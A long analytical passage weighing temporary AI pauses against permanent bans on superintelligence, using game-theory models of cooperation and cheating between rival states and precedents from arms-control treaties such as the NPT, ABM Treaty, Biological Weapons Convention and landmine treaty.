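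AI has also had a false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and critics have ever since used the episode to mock warnings about AI.

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter does not seem to have suffered in the same way, even though the labs ignored it and no catastrophe followed. The institute's 2025 Statement got more than twice as many signatures, and public concern has grown. An actual pause in 2023 might have done more damage. Amodei thinks researchers would have learned little from the models of the time, so companies could have complained that they had stopped for nothing. After the security breaches of 2026, a pause would be harder to dismiss as pointless.

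Bostrom would prefer a brief pause late in development, once researchers can directly study a system close to superintelligence. Such a pause might teach researchers the most, but it would be the hardest to extend because the benefits would seem so close. PauseAI argues that waiting makes any pause harder to win, since more investors will have money at stake and will spend more on lobbying. One reader of *AI pause* thought an early pause was about equally likely to raise or lower the chance of a later one, and there isn't enough evidence to draw a much firmer conclusion.

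### Why opponents may fight a pause as if it were a ban

Companies don't need to be sure that a pause will harden to fight it much harder. At a 10% discount rate, a one-year pause costs investors about 9% of the value of the profits it delays, and a permanent ban costs all of it. If there is a probability h that the pause becomes permanent, their expected loss is

h + (1 − h) × 9%.

If a one-year pause has a 10% chance of becoming permanent, an investor's expected loss doubles to about 18%. A 50% chance raises it to about 55%. An investor who takes this risk seriously could therefore reasonably spend several times as much to defeat the pause as its length alone would justify.

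If opponents expect a pause to become permanent, asking for one loses some of its main political advantage, which is that they have less to lose. That expectation also threatens the coalition behind the pause. Somebody who supports a moratorium "only if we eventually lift it" may drop out if other supporters describe it as the first step towards a ban. Campaigners can't easily tell their most committed members that a pause will lead to a ban while telling companies that it won't, because each side will hear what they tell the other.

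If a pause were more certain to end, companies and cautious legislators would accept it more easily, but people who want a permanent ban would have less reason to campaign for it.

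## Is a promise to stop for a time more credible than a promise to stop for good?

A short pause is the easiest promise to believe, because a cheat has too little time to get far ahead before everyone starts again. The credibility of a longer agreement depends on whether the parties could still punish a cheat. If they could, a ban with no end date should hold better than a pause with a fixed end date. If a single secret breakthrough would put the cheat beyond punishment, neither is very credible, and growing computing power weakens both over time.

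### How rivals can keep a promise nobody enforces

Most of the theory concerns rival states, which have no court to enforce their promises. Suppose two governments decide every year whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets R = 3. If both race, each gets P = 1, because racing is expensive and dangerous. If only one races, it gets T = 5 and the other gets 0. In any single year, each government does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and AI companies face it too.

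Repetition can change this, because a government that cheats this year may lose the other's restraint in later years. How much that matters depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the value it puts today on a payoff of 1 next year. Suppose both follow a harsh rule called a grim trigger, under which each holds back until the other races and then races for ever. Keeping the agreement is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

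Cheating earns T once and P every year afterwards, which is worth

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Setting the first to be at least as large as the second and multiplying through by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), so restraint can last if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold discount factor is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 values keeping the agreement at 30 and cheating at 14, so it keeps the agreement. At 0.4, it values keeping the agreement at 5 and cheating at about 5.7, so it cheats.

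A "year" here means the time the other side takes to notice cheating and respond. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, cheating would have to stay hidden for nearly seven years to be worthwhile. But if racing alone were worth 20 a year, the other side would have to respond within about a year to deter cheating.

People respond to these thresholds, at least in a laboratory. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had 390 students play prisoner's dilemmas for money, and a die roll after each round decided whether the game continued. In some games the chance of another round was one half. In theory, that was high enough to sustain cooperation under one set of payoffs, where the threshold was 0.45, but too low under another, where it was 0.54. Both players cooperated 19% of the time in the first case and 3% in the second. Meeting the threshold therefore helps but guarantees little.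 Mutual racing is also stable, since neither side gains by holding back alone.

### What a known last day does

Now suppose the governments agree to a five-year pause. In the fifth year, neither risks losing the other's future restraint by racing, so both race. Both expect this, so they also race in the fourth year, because holding back would gain them nothing in the fifth. The same reasoning applies to the third, second and first years. Game theorists call this backward induction, and taken literally it means that a pause with a known end date never starts.

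Dal Bó's students cooperated more than that. Some of their games lasted exactly four rounds, while others had a 75% chance of continuing after each round and so averaged four. The known end date reduced cooperation somewhat in the first round, when 35% cooperated in the fixed games and 46% in the open-ended ones, and much more by the fourth, when the figures were 11% and 35%.

An uncertain end does less harm. If an agreement has a chance q of surviving each year, next year's restraint is worth only q times as much, so the condition becomes

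δq ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With δ = 0.9 and the original payoffs, q must be at least 56%. An agreement that both sides expect to last only a little over two years can therefore hold, as long as nobody knows which year will be the last. This is an argument for ending a pause when a test is met rather than on a fixed date.

The credibility of either promise depends on how long the parties expect the agreement to last, rather than on its stated duration. If two governments think a permanent ban has a 60% chance of surviving each year and a renewable pause has a 90% chance, they have less reason to honour the ban.

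The model also leaves out the two governments' other dealings. When an AI pause expired, they would still have trade, borders and other weapons to negotiate over, so a government that caught the other cheating in the last month could retaliate in those negotiations. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives a different reason for putting little weight on last-round effects: they can disappear if the parties are slightly unsure when the last round will be.

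A more serious omission is that one act of cheating might end the game. Fearon points out that tit-for-tat may not work in a civil war, because a faction that seizes the state can disarm the others before they retaliate. Superintelligence might give a country the same kind of advantage. Suppose a cheat has a chance p of a breakthrough that lets it collect T for ever, and otherwise faces the usual punishment. The condition is then

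δ(1 − p) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With δ = 0.9, a government cheats once p exceeds about 44%, and it would cheat at a lower p if the breakthrough were worth more than 5 a year. If p is close to 1, even a perfectly patient government cheats. A permanent ban then loses its main theoretical advantage, because the prospect of many more years of cooperation deters a government only if it expects to need that cooperation.

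### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

All of this assumes that countries do better if they all hold back than if they all race, which some governments may doubt. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both race get a payoff of 68 each before counting the risk of disaster, and two who both develop safely get 59 each. Restraint is better for both only if racing carries more than about a 13% chance of losing everything. A government that thinks the risk is lower than that has no reason to sign a ban or a pause.

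A government that thinks the danger is very large may keep a promise to pause without any threat of punishment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, some of whom work for the Future of Life Institute) models two states that each choose once between racing and a moratorium. In the model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. For evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, the formulas imply that each state will pause if the other does once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each would pause even if the other raced. Between those figures, both pausing and both racing are stable, so the states mainly need to trust each other.

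Anyone who takes extinction seriously would presumably choose a number well above nine. But Roussel and colleagues concede that a game played over time could have a different result. They expect pausing might be rational only until more safety research is worth less than getting ahead of the rival. If so, a state could sincerely want a pause without intending to stop for good.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also gives some reason to prefer a limit that can loosen. In its model, two firms can race or keep their systems at a level that safety research has already made safe. A disaster would end both firms' profits. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research is fast, because the firms can keep improving their products as the safe level rises. Suppose the risk is the same at every level beyond the safe one. The risk needed to sustain restraint is then five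 times as high when safety research moves at half the maximum speed of AI development as when it moves at nine-tenths of that speed. As safety research slows towards a standstill, the required risk approaches ten times what it is at nine-tenths.

A permanent ban puts the parties in roughly that last position, since no amount of safety research would let them go further. The comparison fits a narrow ban on superintelligence a little less well, because companies could keep improving ordinary AI.

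### A longer promise is harder to negotiate

A long shadow of the future also makes a deal harder to reach. Fearon divides cooperation into two stages, bargaining over which deal to adopt and then keeping it. The second stage is the repeated game above, so patience and quick detection make a deal easier to enforce. In the first stage, each state prefers a different one of two possible deals, and both hold out in the hope that the other will give in.

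Patience makes this stage worse. A state that cares about the distant future gains more from better terms, because it will enjoy them for longer, and it minds waiting less. If the deals differ in value by g a year and having no deal costs the two states c₁ and c₂ a year, the expected delay (when they don't settle at once) is

g / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − g]),

where r is the rate at which they discount the future. In one of Fearon's examples, g is 1, each state loses 5 a year without a deal, and r is 10%. The expected delay is then one year. At 5% it is two years, and at 1% it is ten.

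The terms of a permanent ban would include who inspects whom, where to draw the line between ordinary AI and superintelligence, and whether the leading country keeps its lead. A country that was behind would be agreeing to stay behind indefinitely. It could accept that for six months, but it would have good reason to hold out for better terms if they were permanent. Lopsided terms are also harder to enforce. If joint restraint is worth only 2 to the weaker country, its threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

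Fearon extends the result to deals whose benefits end at a fixed time, and finds that states agree on these faster. In the example above, a limit that ended one year after talks began would cut the expected delay from a year to less than five weeks. This works only if the end date is set in advance, so that time spent negotiating shortens the pause. A pause lasting six months from the date of signature would take as long to negotiate as a permanent ban, because in Fearon's model the shorter deal reduces the gain from holding out and the loss from waiting by the same proportion. Campaigners who want a quick agreement should therefore propose a pause that ends on a specific calendar date.

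The terms of a first pause could also matter long after it expired. Negotiators tend to start from the last agreement, so a country might fight over a six-month pause as if it set the rules for the next ten years.

Fearon's evidence for the theory is suggestive at best. He reads the early Cold War arms race as a long standoff over terms. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, governments made the decisive concessions just before the American negotiators' authority expired. But Fearon had no good way to measure how much governments valued the future. The long delays in his model also depend on the assumption that only two deals are possible. Negotiators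 who can agree on something in between may settle much sooner.

He points out that states have no reason to bargain seriously over the terms of a deal they expect to collapse. If the United States and China spent months arguing over the details of a superintelligence treaty, that would be a fairly good sign that both expected it to work.

### When today's best plan is not tomorrow's best choice

A government can also break a promise that it made sincerely. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the best plan today may no longer be the best when the time comes to carry it out, even if the government's goals have not changed. Economists call this time inconsistency. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody built on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams to protect houses there. But once the houses exist, protecting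 them is sensible, and people build because they expect the government to do so.

Under a permanent ban, AI companies are in the position of the people building on the flood plain. The government announces that it will never allow superintelligence, hoping that the companies will invest in something else. But if superintelligence later looks safe and close, lifting the ban may be popular, especially if the companies have kept their chips and researchers. Companies that foresee this have a reason to keep both, which makes the ban more likely to end.

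A government that imposes a pause makes two promises, and it may want to break either. It promises companies that they can resume on a certain date. But by then the companies have already complied, and extending the pause by a few months may look safer than ending it, which is how Bostrom thinks a pause could continue indefinitely. The government also promises worried voters that the pause will be long enough to make AI safe. If it isn't, the government may still let the pause lapse because the data centres are full and investors are impatient.

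These temptations are smaller over six months than over decades. The officials who end a short pause will mostly be the ones who began it, and they will have learned little that changes their minds. A permanent ban has to bind future officials, who will know things about AI that nobody knows now.

One remedy is a rule that is hard to change. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action in all circumstances, such as "no flood relief, period", from rules that set out in advance how to respond to different circumstances. A permanent ban is the first kind and a conditional ban is the second. The conditional ban should be easier to stick to, because it already permits what a later government would most want, which is to build superintelligence once it is safe. But a government could still undermine it by lowering the safety standard because a rival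 is close.

Another remedy is to make the promise expensive to reverse. A government that wanted a permanent ban could dismantle the largest training clusters. It could hardly do this under a pause, because it would have promised companies that they could start again.

### A clock that runs during the pause

Even if both countries keep their word, a pause can get harder to sustain. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop trying to make AI more capable but continue safety research and keep adding chips. Computing power doubles every six months, but because extra chips bring diminishing returns, the speed at which a lab could do research doubles only every year.

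If the follower started cheating on the first day of the pause, it would take 12 months to catch up. That is longer than its six-month lag because 81% of its initial progress comes from picking up the leader's discoveries, and fewer of these are left as it gets closer to a leader that has stopped. If it started a year into the pause, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, even though the gap between the two countries' systems would look the same throughout.

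The leader has to discover the cheating and restart before the follower catches up. Gan reuses the earlier game's yearly payoffs as totals, with 3.2 for cheating alone (T), 2.5 for joint restraint (R) and 1 for joint racing (P). The fraction (T − R) / (T − P) is then 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. Here it is the lowest chance of being caught in time that will deter a country from cheating. As the time the follower needs to catch up shrinks, inspectors have to find cheating faster to keep that chance at 32%, which costs more. After 18.9 months, the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to the two countries.

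| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8, near the end of the planned 36-month pause |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

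The wide range shows that 18.9 months is an illustration, not a forecast. Gan had no evidence on which to base the payoffs. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in the main example the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. And a 32% chance of catching a cheat means a 68% chance of missing one, a risk few governments would accept with something they thought could kill everyone.

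Fear of catastrophe can also weaken the agreement. Gan's main example assumes fairly mild risks. If development at full speed had a 75% chance of causing catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. A government that fully accepted the case for a permanent ban would have the same problem, since it could not credibly threaten to build superintelligence as a punishment.

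The main result favours short pauses, and that direction is more reliable than the date it gives. A follower that needed 12 months to catch up would still be behind when the leader restarted after a six-month pause, even if nobody noticed the cheating. But a follower that was only six months behind and had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, before the pause ended. A pause of several years would give either rival enough time to catch up. The five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would run more than three years past the limit in Gan's main example.

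A permanent ban does worst because the time needed to cheat falls towards zero as long as computing power keeps growing. If payoffs and inspection costs stay fixed, the agreement eventually fails. Computing power cannot double every six months for ever, since ten years of that would multiply it about a million times. But for the ban to hold, growth would have to stop before cheating became too quick.

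### Would capping chips stop the clock?

Capping chips should help a great deal. This is an inference from Gan's assumptions, since the result depends on computing power growing during the pause. If an agreement froze total computing power, a secret programme begun in the tenth year would have no more of it than one begun in the first, and would need about as long to catch up. The cap would have to cover computing power rather than the number of chips, or countries could replace old chips with faster ones. It would also have to count undeclared chips.

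If worn-out chips were not replaced, a ban might become easier to police over time. Better software would work against this by getting more out of the remaining chips.

The main drawback of a permanent cap is political. Ordinary AI runs on the same chips, so the cap would also limit business that a narrow ban would spare, and cloud providers and chipmakers would join the opposition. The permanent ban most likely to last is therefore much harder to pass than the one most people have in mind when they tell a pollster that nobody should ever build superintelligence. A one-year pause could work without a cap, at least against a rival that was well behind.

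### Getting ready to restart

Chips that pile up during a pause also shorten the delay it achieves. In Gan's example, the leader would normally take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. After a 36-month pause, the leader would have 64 times as much computing power and would need only 3.6 months, so the pause would delay the more advanced AI by less than 22 months. By the same equations, a one-year pause would delay it by about five months.

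Some of the lost time may not matter if researchers use the pause well. Gan estimates that three years of safety research would cut the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 2.3%. But this estimate assumes that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other's AI. People would also have much less time to notice a problem once development resumed.

During a temporary pause, companies could prepare to restart without breaking any rule. They could take delivery of chips they had already ordered, collect data, write training code and plan their first experiments. If the end date were fixed, they would know when to have everything ready. Cheating would also be harder to spot in the last few months, because a team preparing for a training run looks much like one that has secretly started.

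A cap on computing power would prevent most of the rush when a pause ends, as would a restart in steps, each allowing somewhat larger training runs than the last. A permanent ban gives companies nothing to prepare for if they believe it will last. If they expect a later government to repeal it, they will prepare anyway, and they will have had longer to do it.

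## What do existing treaties show about duration and exit?

A "permanent" arms control treaty usually lets any party leave on three to twelve months' notice. A government that signed a permanent ban on superintelligence would therefore probably keep a legal right to abandon it within a year. States often prefer a fixed term when they can't foresee how an agreement will affect them. A fixed term can later become indefinite, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's did. But short notice periods are safe only if nobody can gain a large advantage in a few months, which may not be true of AI.

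### When a treaty has no exit clause

The default rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969. China is a party. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though it treats much of the text as binding custom.

Under Article 54, a treaty ends, or a party leaves it, either as the treaty provides or with the consent of every party. Article 56 covers treaties with no provision for ending or leaving. A party can leave one of these only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give at least 12 months' notice.

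Article 56 is vague because its drafters disagreed, as Helfer (2012) explains in *Terminating Treaties*. In 1957 Gerald Fitzmaurice, who reported to the United Nations commission that drafted the convention, assumed that a treaty without an exit clause would last until all its parties agreed to end it, with exceptions for alliances and trade agreements. His successor, Humphrey Waldock, rejected that assumption and listed the kinds of treaty that states could and could not leave. He thought disarmament treaties should continue indefinitely. Other drafters would not accept his lists, so the final text refers only to the parties' intentions and the treaty's nature.

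A ban on superintelligence with no exit clause would probably be hard to leave lawfully, since it would resemble a disarmament treaty. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which also has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no party could withdraw, and the Secretary-General thought North Korea needed the consent of all the other parties. North Korea seems to have given in, and in 2000 it submitted an overdue report on its compliance. But its citizens gained little from its continued membership, because a government can ignore a treaty without leaving it.

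Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party withdraw after a "fundamental change of circumstances", but only under narrow conditions. The original circumstances must have been an essential reason for the parties' consent, the change must radically transform the obligations that remain, and the parties must not have foreseen it. Finke suggests that an AI treaty might meet this test if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That seems doubtful, because negotiators would have discussed this danger and could hardly claim that they had not foreseen it.

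A government that wanted to leave because superintelligence had come to look safe would face the same problem. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to release Hungary from a treaty on Danube dams, finding that advances in environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseen. Advances in AI safety would be even easier to foresee, so a government that wants to be sure it can leave will insist on an exit clause.

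### Unlimited duration, with a way out

In a random sample of 234 international agreements, 70% let a party withdraw, according to *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016). 19% had an escape clause, which lets a party set aside an obligation in special circumstances without leaving the agreement. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, had no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no limit on their duration.

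In *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (2019), Helfer says he knows of no international instrument that expressly forbids its members from ever leaving, so a treaty that did might be the first.

The usual notice period for withdrawal is six or twelve months, and most treaties don't require a reason. Arms control treaties do, and their standard wording allows a party to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It has to tell the other parties what those events are, but they have no power to reject its explanation.

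Withdrawal is uncommon. Helfer found that only 191 of 5,416 multilateral agreements (3.5%) lost a member between 1945 and 2004. Those 191 had 1,546 withdrawals in total, about eight each on average, so departures seem to come in clusters. These figures are only mildly encouraging for a superintelligence treaty, because it would require much more of its members than most treaties do.

An exit clause may also bring in members who would otherwise stay out. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the theory. A state can join knowing that it could leave if others did or if conditions changed, and a long notice period makes it harder to leave suddenly for a quick advantage. The departing state must obey the treaty until the notice period ends, so it could not lawfully start a forbidden training run as soon as it announced its withdrawal.

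### Why states choose fixed terms

Koremenos argues that governments limit an agreement's duration mainly because they don't know how it will work out for them, and that they expect to negotiate again. To test this, she drew a random sample of UN-registered agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of researchers judged what problem each agreement was meant to solve. A separate group recorded the features of its text, so that neither set of judgements would influence the other.

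*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) found that states were more likely to choose a fixed term when uncertainty was high and when they were averse to risk, and less likely when a fixed term was burdensome. The table compares Koremenos's estimates of uncertainty, from her 2009 working paper *The Continent of International Law*, with the share of agreements that had a fixed term. The second column combines her figures as reported by Helfer, by Onderco in *Networked Nonproliferation*, and in *(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of her 2016 book.

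| Subject | Agreements with high uncertainty about the future | Agreements with a fixed term |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 80% | Nearly 80% |
| Security | 68% | About half |
| Environment | 48% | Just over half |
| Human rights | 43% | 44% |

Security agreements are the exception, with fixed terms less common than the uncertainty in that area would suggest. Governments may worry that a temporary limit on weapons would encourage everyone to prepare for the day it ended. But each category except economics had only about 25 agreements, and the figures come from slightly different versions of the sample, so the gap could be due to chance.

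AI is about as uncertain as any subject governments have negotiated over, and Koremenos's findings suggest that governments would ask for a fixed term. The findings don't show that a fixed term would make agreement more likely, because her sample contains only negotiations that succeeded. Many of the agreements in the sample are also bilateral deals on routine matters.

Agreements with a fixed term seem to take less time to negotiate. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as agreements that had one or were otherwise short-term. This fits Fearon's theory that states bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. Some of the difference may arise because harder subjects take longer to settle and also need lasting rules.

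Koremenos also argues that a fixed term can make a promise more believable. Her example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which raised prices by giving each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries expected their own production to grow. The exporters would have found it almost impossible to agree on a permanent division, but they could all accept a temporary one, and they changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) records that Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

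The coffee exporters had less reason to cheat as the end date approached because they expected another agreement to follow. This seems to contradict the theory that a known end date tempts everyone to cheat. A fixed-term AI pause could work the same way if both sides expected to renew it, and the country that was behind might more easily accept a temporary disadvantage. But a country that lost a race to superintelligence might be unable to recover, whereas coffee exporters could correct an unfair quota a few years later.

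A permanent treaty may also require very little. Koremenos points out that the United States has ratified several human rights treaties of indefinite duration that were so vaguely worded that it had to change little of its behaviour. The temporary coffee agreements arguably committed it to more. A permanent ban on "dangerous superintelligence" that left each government to define the term could be easier to sign than a one-year pause with inspectors.

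### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty began with 25 years

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best precedent for a restriction that starts with a fixed term and becomes indefinite. It forbids most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons and commits the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union both proposed that it last indefinitely in their drafts of 1965 and 1967.

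According to Onderco, the main resistance came from American allies that the treaty would prevent from building a bomb. A senior German official feared that it would leave German industry less able to keep up with modern technology. The Swiss government thought an unlimited commitment "hardly conceivable" in a field changing so quickly and unpredictably. It also objected that countries without nuclear weapons could not commit themselves for ever if the nuclear powers failed to limit their own arsenals. The Italian delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, warned against putting future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst.

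American officials had expected to satisfy these governments with a conference after five years to review how the treaty was working, but that wasn't enough. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, with each state free to leave at the end on six months' notice. The Soviet Union refused to make leaving that easy. The negotiators dropped the easy exit but kept a fixed term, which they set at 25 years. One historian thinks they chose that number because the nuclear age was then barely 25 years old.

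Several countries were dissatisfied with the 25-year term. Germany had wanted five to ten years, and Tanzania complained that developing countries would be stuck in technological backwardness for a quarter of a century. Italy tried to restore its exit clause, which drew an irritated letter from US Secretary of State Dean Rusk. Italy still voted for the final draft.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. Under Article X, the parties would meet after 25 years and decide by majority whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or extend it "for an additional fixed period or periods". They could not choose to let it lapse at once. Article X also lets any party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

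These objections would probably come up again in talks on AI. A country that was behind would fear being held in that position, and every government would worry about renouncing a technology nobody understood yet. The allies cared about the danger of the bomb and still demanded a fixed term, so a government that asks for an AI treaty to expire may also take the danger seriously.

### How it became permanent

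By 1995 the American allies had changed their minds. Onderco attributes this to American military help and security guarantees, and to a growing belief in countries such as Germany that nuclear weapons were undesirable. The treaty's fixed term had given these governments 25 years to learn that they did not need nuclear weapons.

Opposition now came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. They wanted to keep the treaty, but they complained that the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm, and an expiry date gave them something to bargain with. Their alternatives included a conditional extension and two kinds of rolling extension. The "green light" version would have ended the treaty after each period unless a majority voted to continue, while the "red light" version would have continued it unless a majority voted to stop.

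The United States campaigned to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. During the conference in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995, Canada collected signatures in favour from more than 100 governments, already a majority. Opponents could see that they would lose a vote, so they concentrated on what they could get in return for accepting the extension.

South Africa, which had recently dismantled its own nuclear weapons, proposed much of the compromise on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The parties promised stronger reviews every five years and adopted disarmament principles that called for a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996 and early talks on banning the production of material for bombs. Arab governments, which objected to Israel's nuclear arsenal, got a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The parties then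 agreed "without a vote" to extend the treaty indefinitely, according to the fact sheet *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011).

The states that gave up the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's expiry date did badly out of this bargain. Governments adopted a test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. Talks on banning the production of material for nuclear bombs have made almost no progress, and the proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction doesn't exist. Once the Non-Proliferation Treaty was permanent, those states could no longer threaten to let it end. A country asked to make an AI pause permanent would be wise to wait until it has received what it was promised before voting for it.

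The procedure used to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 is more encouraging for campaigners for a permanent ban. The parties had agreed when they joined that a majority could decide on an extension, so no parliament had to ratify the treaty again. In the United States, a treaty normally needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. An AI treaty with a clause like Article X could win those votes as a temporary measure and later become indefinite without a second ratification. But a careful senator would notice this and might demand another vote before any extension.

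The timing was also lucky, because the conference took place soon after the Cold War, when Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had just agreed to give up the Soviet weapons on their territory. A treaty with a fixed date depends heavily on how well its members are getting along when that date arrives.

### Five treaties compared

| Treaty | In force from | Duration | Notice needed to leave | Outcome |
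|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | 25 years, then indefinite | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal, which many states don't recognise |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | Unlimited | Three months | No withdrawals, but a large Soviet violation |
| Landmine treaty | 1999 | Unlimited | Six months, or longer in wartime | Five European states gave notice in 2025 |
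| New START | 2011 | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Three months | Expired in February 2026 |

New START reached its end date at a much worse time than the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. In February 2021, days before it was due to expire, the two countries extended it for the full five years it allowed. Russia invaded Ukraine a year later and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The text allowed no further extension, so the two governments would have had to negotiate a new treaty during the war. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement.

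The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but America withdrew from it. The treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, so that neither superpower would need to build more missiles to get through the other's shield. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice, arguing that the treaty prevented America from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but did little about it, and the two presidents signed another arms treaty before the six months were up.

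George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking Congress. The Senate had approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, and when 32 members of the House sued over the withdrawal, a judge dismissed the case. A permanent ban in a treaty may therefore be much weaker in the United States than one in an ordinary statute, which a president can't repeal alone. Congress could protect an AI ban by also passing it as a domestic law, or it could forbid the president to leave the treaty without its consent, as it did for NATO in 2023. Other countries already have such rules. Helfer describes how a South African court ruled in 2017 that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the government then revoked its notice of withdrawal.

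Even so, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted nearly 30 years, about twice as long as New START. Another unlimited treaty banned American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles. It lasted 31 years, until the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Whether a treaty continues or expires by default may matter, as it does for American laws, because a government that leaves an unlimited treaty has to take the blame, but three treaties are too few to prove it.

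No country has ever withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, a permanent ban with 189 parties. But the Soviet Union, a founding member, secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a party. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the treaty violations in 1992.

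The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, so the Soviet Union could break it without leaving. That suggests an exit clause is a secondary problem for a ban on superintelligence. If inspectors can't find a secret project, a government that wants one will prefer to cheat, because giving notice of withdrawal would alert its rivals.

The landmine treaty is a better test of whether a moral prohibition can survive a threat from outside. Russia never joined it, and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the members closest to Russia began to doubt whether they could safely give up mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice of withdrawal between June and August 2025 and left between December 2025 and February 2026. Finland's parliament voted to leave by 157 to 18.

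These governments left the mine ban treaty because a dangerous neighbour had kept its mines, not because they had decided mines were harmless. More than 150 other members stayed, but a ban on superintelligence could fail completely if a single member with enough chips left for the same reason.

The landmine treaty also makes it hard to leave during a war, when the temptation is greatest. If a state is at war when its six-month notice period ends, it remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the text does not provide for. A similar rule in an AI treaty might delay a cautious government, but it would probably not restrain one that thought it was about to lose a war.

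### How much notice would an AI treaty need?

A notice period protects the other parties only if it is long compared with the time a departing country needs to gain an advantage. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and began building the battleship Yamato in 1937, but the ship did not enter service until the end of 1941, so Japan's rivals had seven years' warning. The United States put its first new interceptor in a silo two years after it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

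A few months could matter much more with AI. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. He also reports that the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months, though one frontier facility took about four.

Suppose an AI treaty has made its members dismantle their largest training clusters. One member gives notice of withdrawal and is ready to train on the day the notice period ends. Its rival starts rebuilding on the day it learns of the notice. The table shows how much later the rival could start training.

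| Notice period | Rival needs 4 months to rebuild | Rival needs 12 months to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | One month behind | Nine months behind |
| Six months | Level | Six months behind |
| Twelve months | Level | Level |

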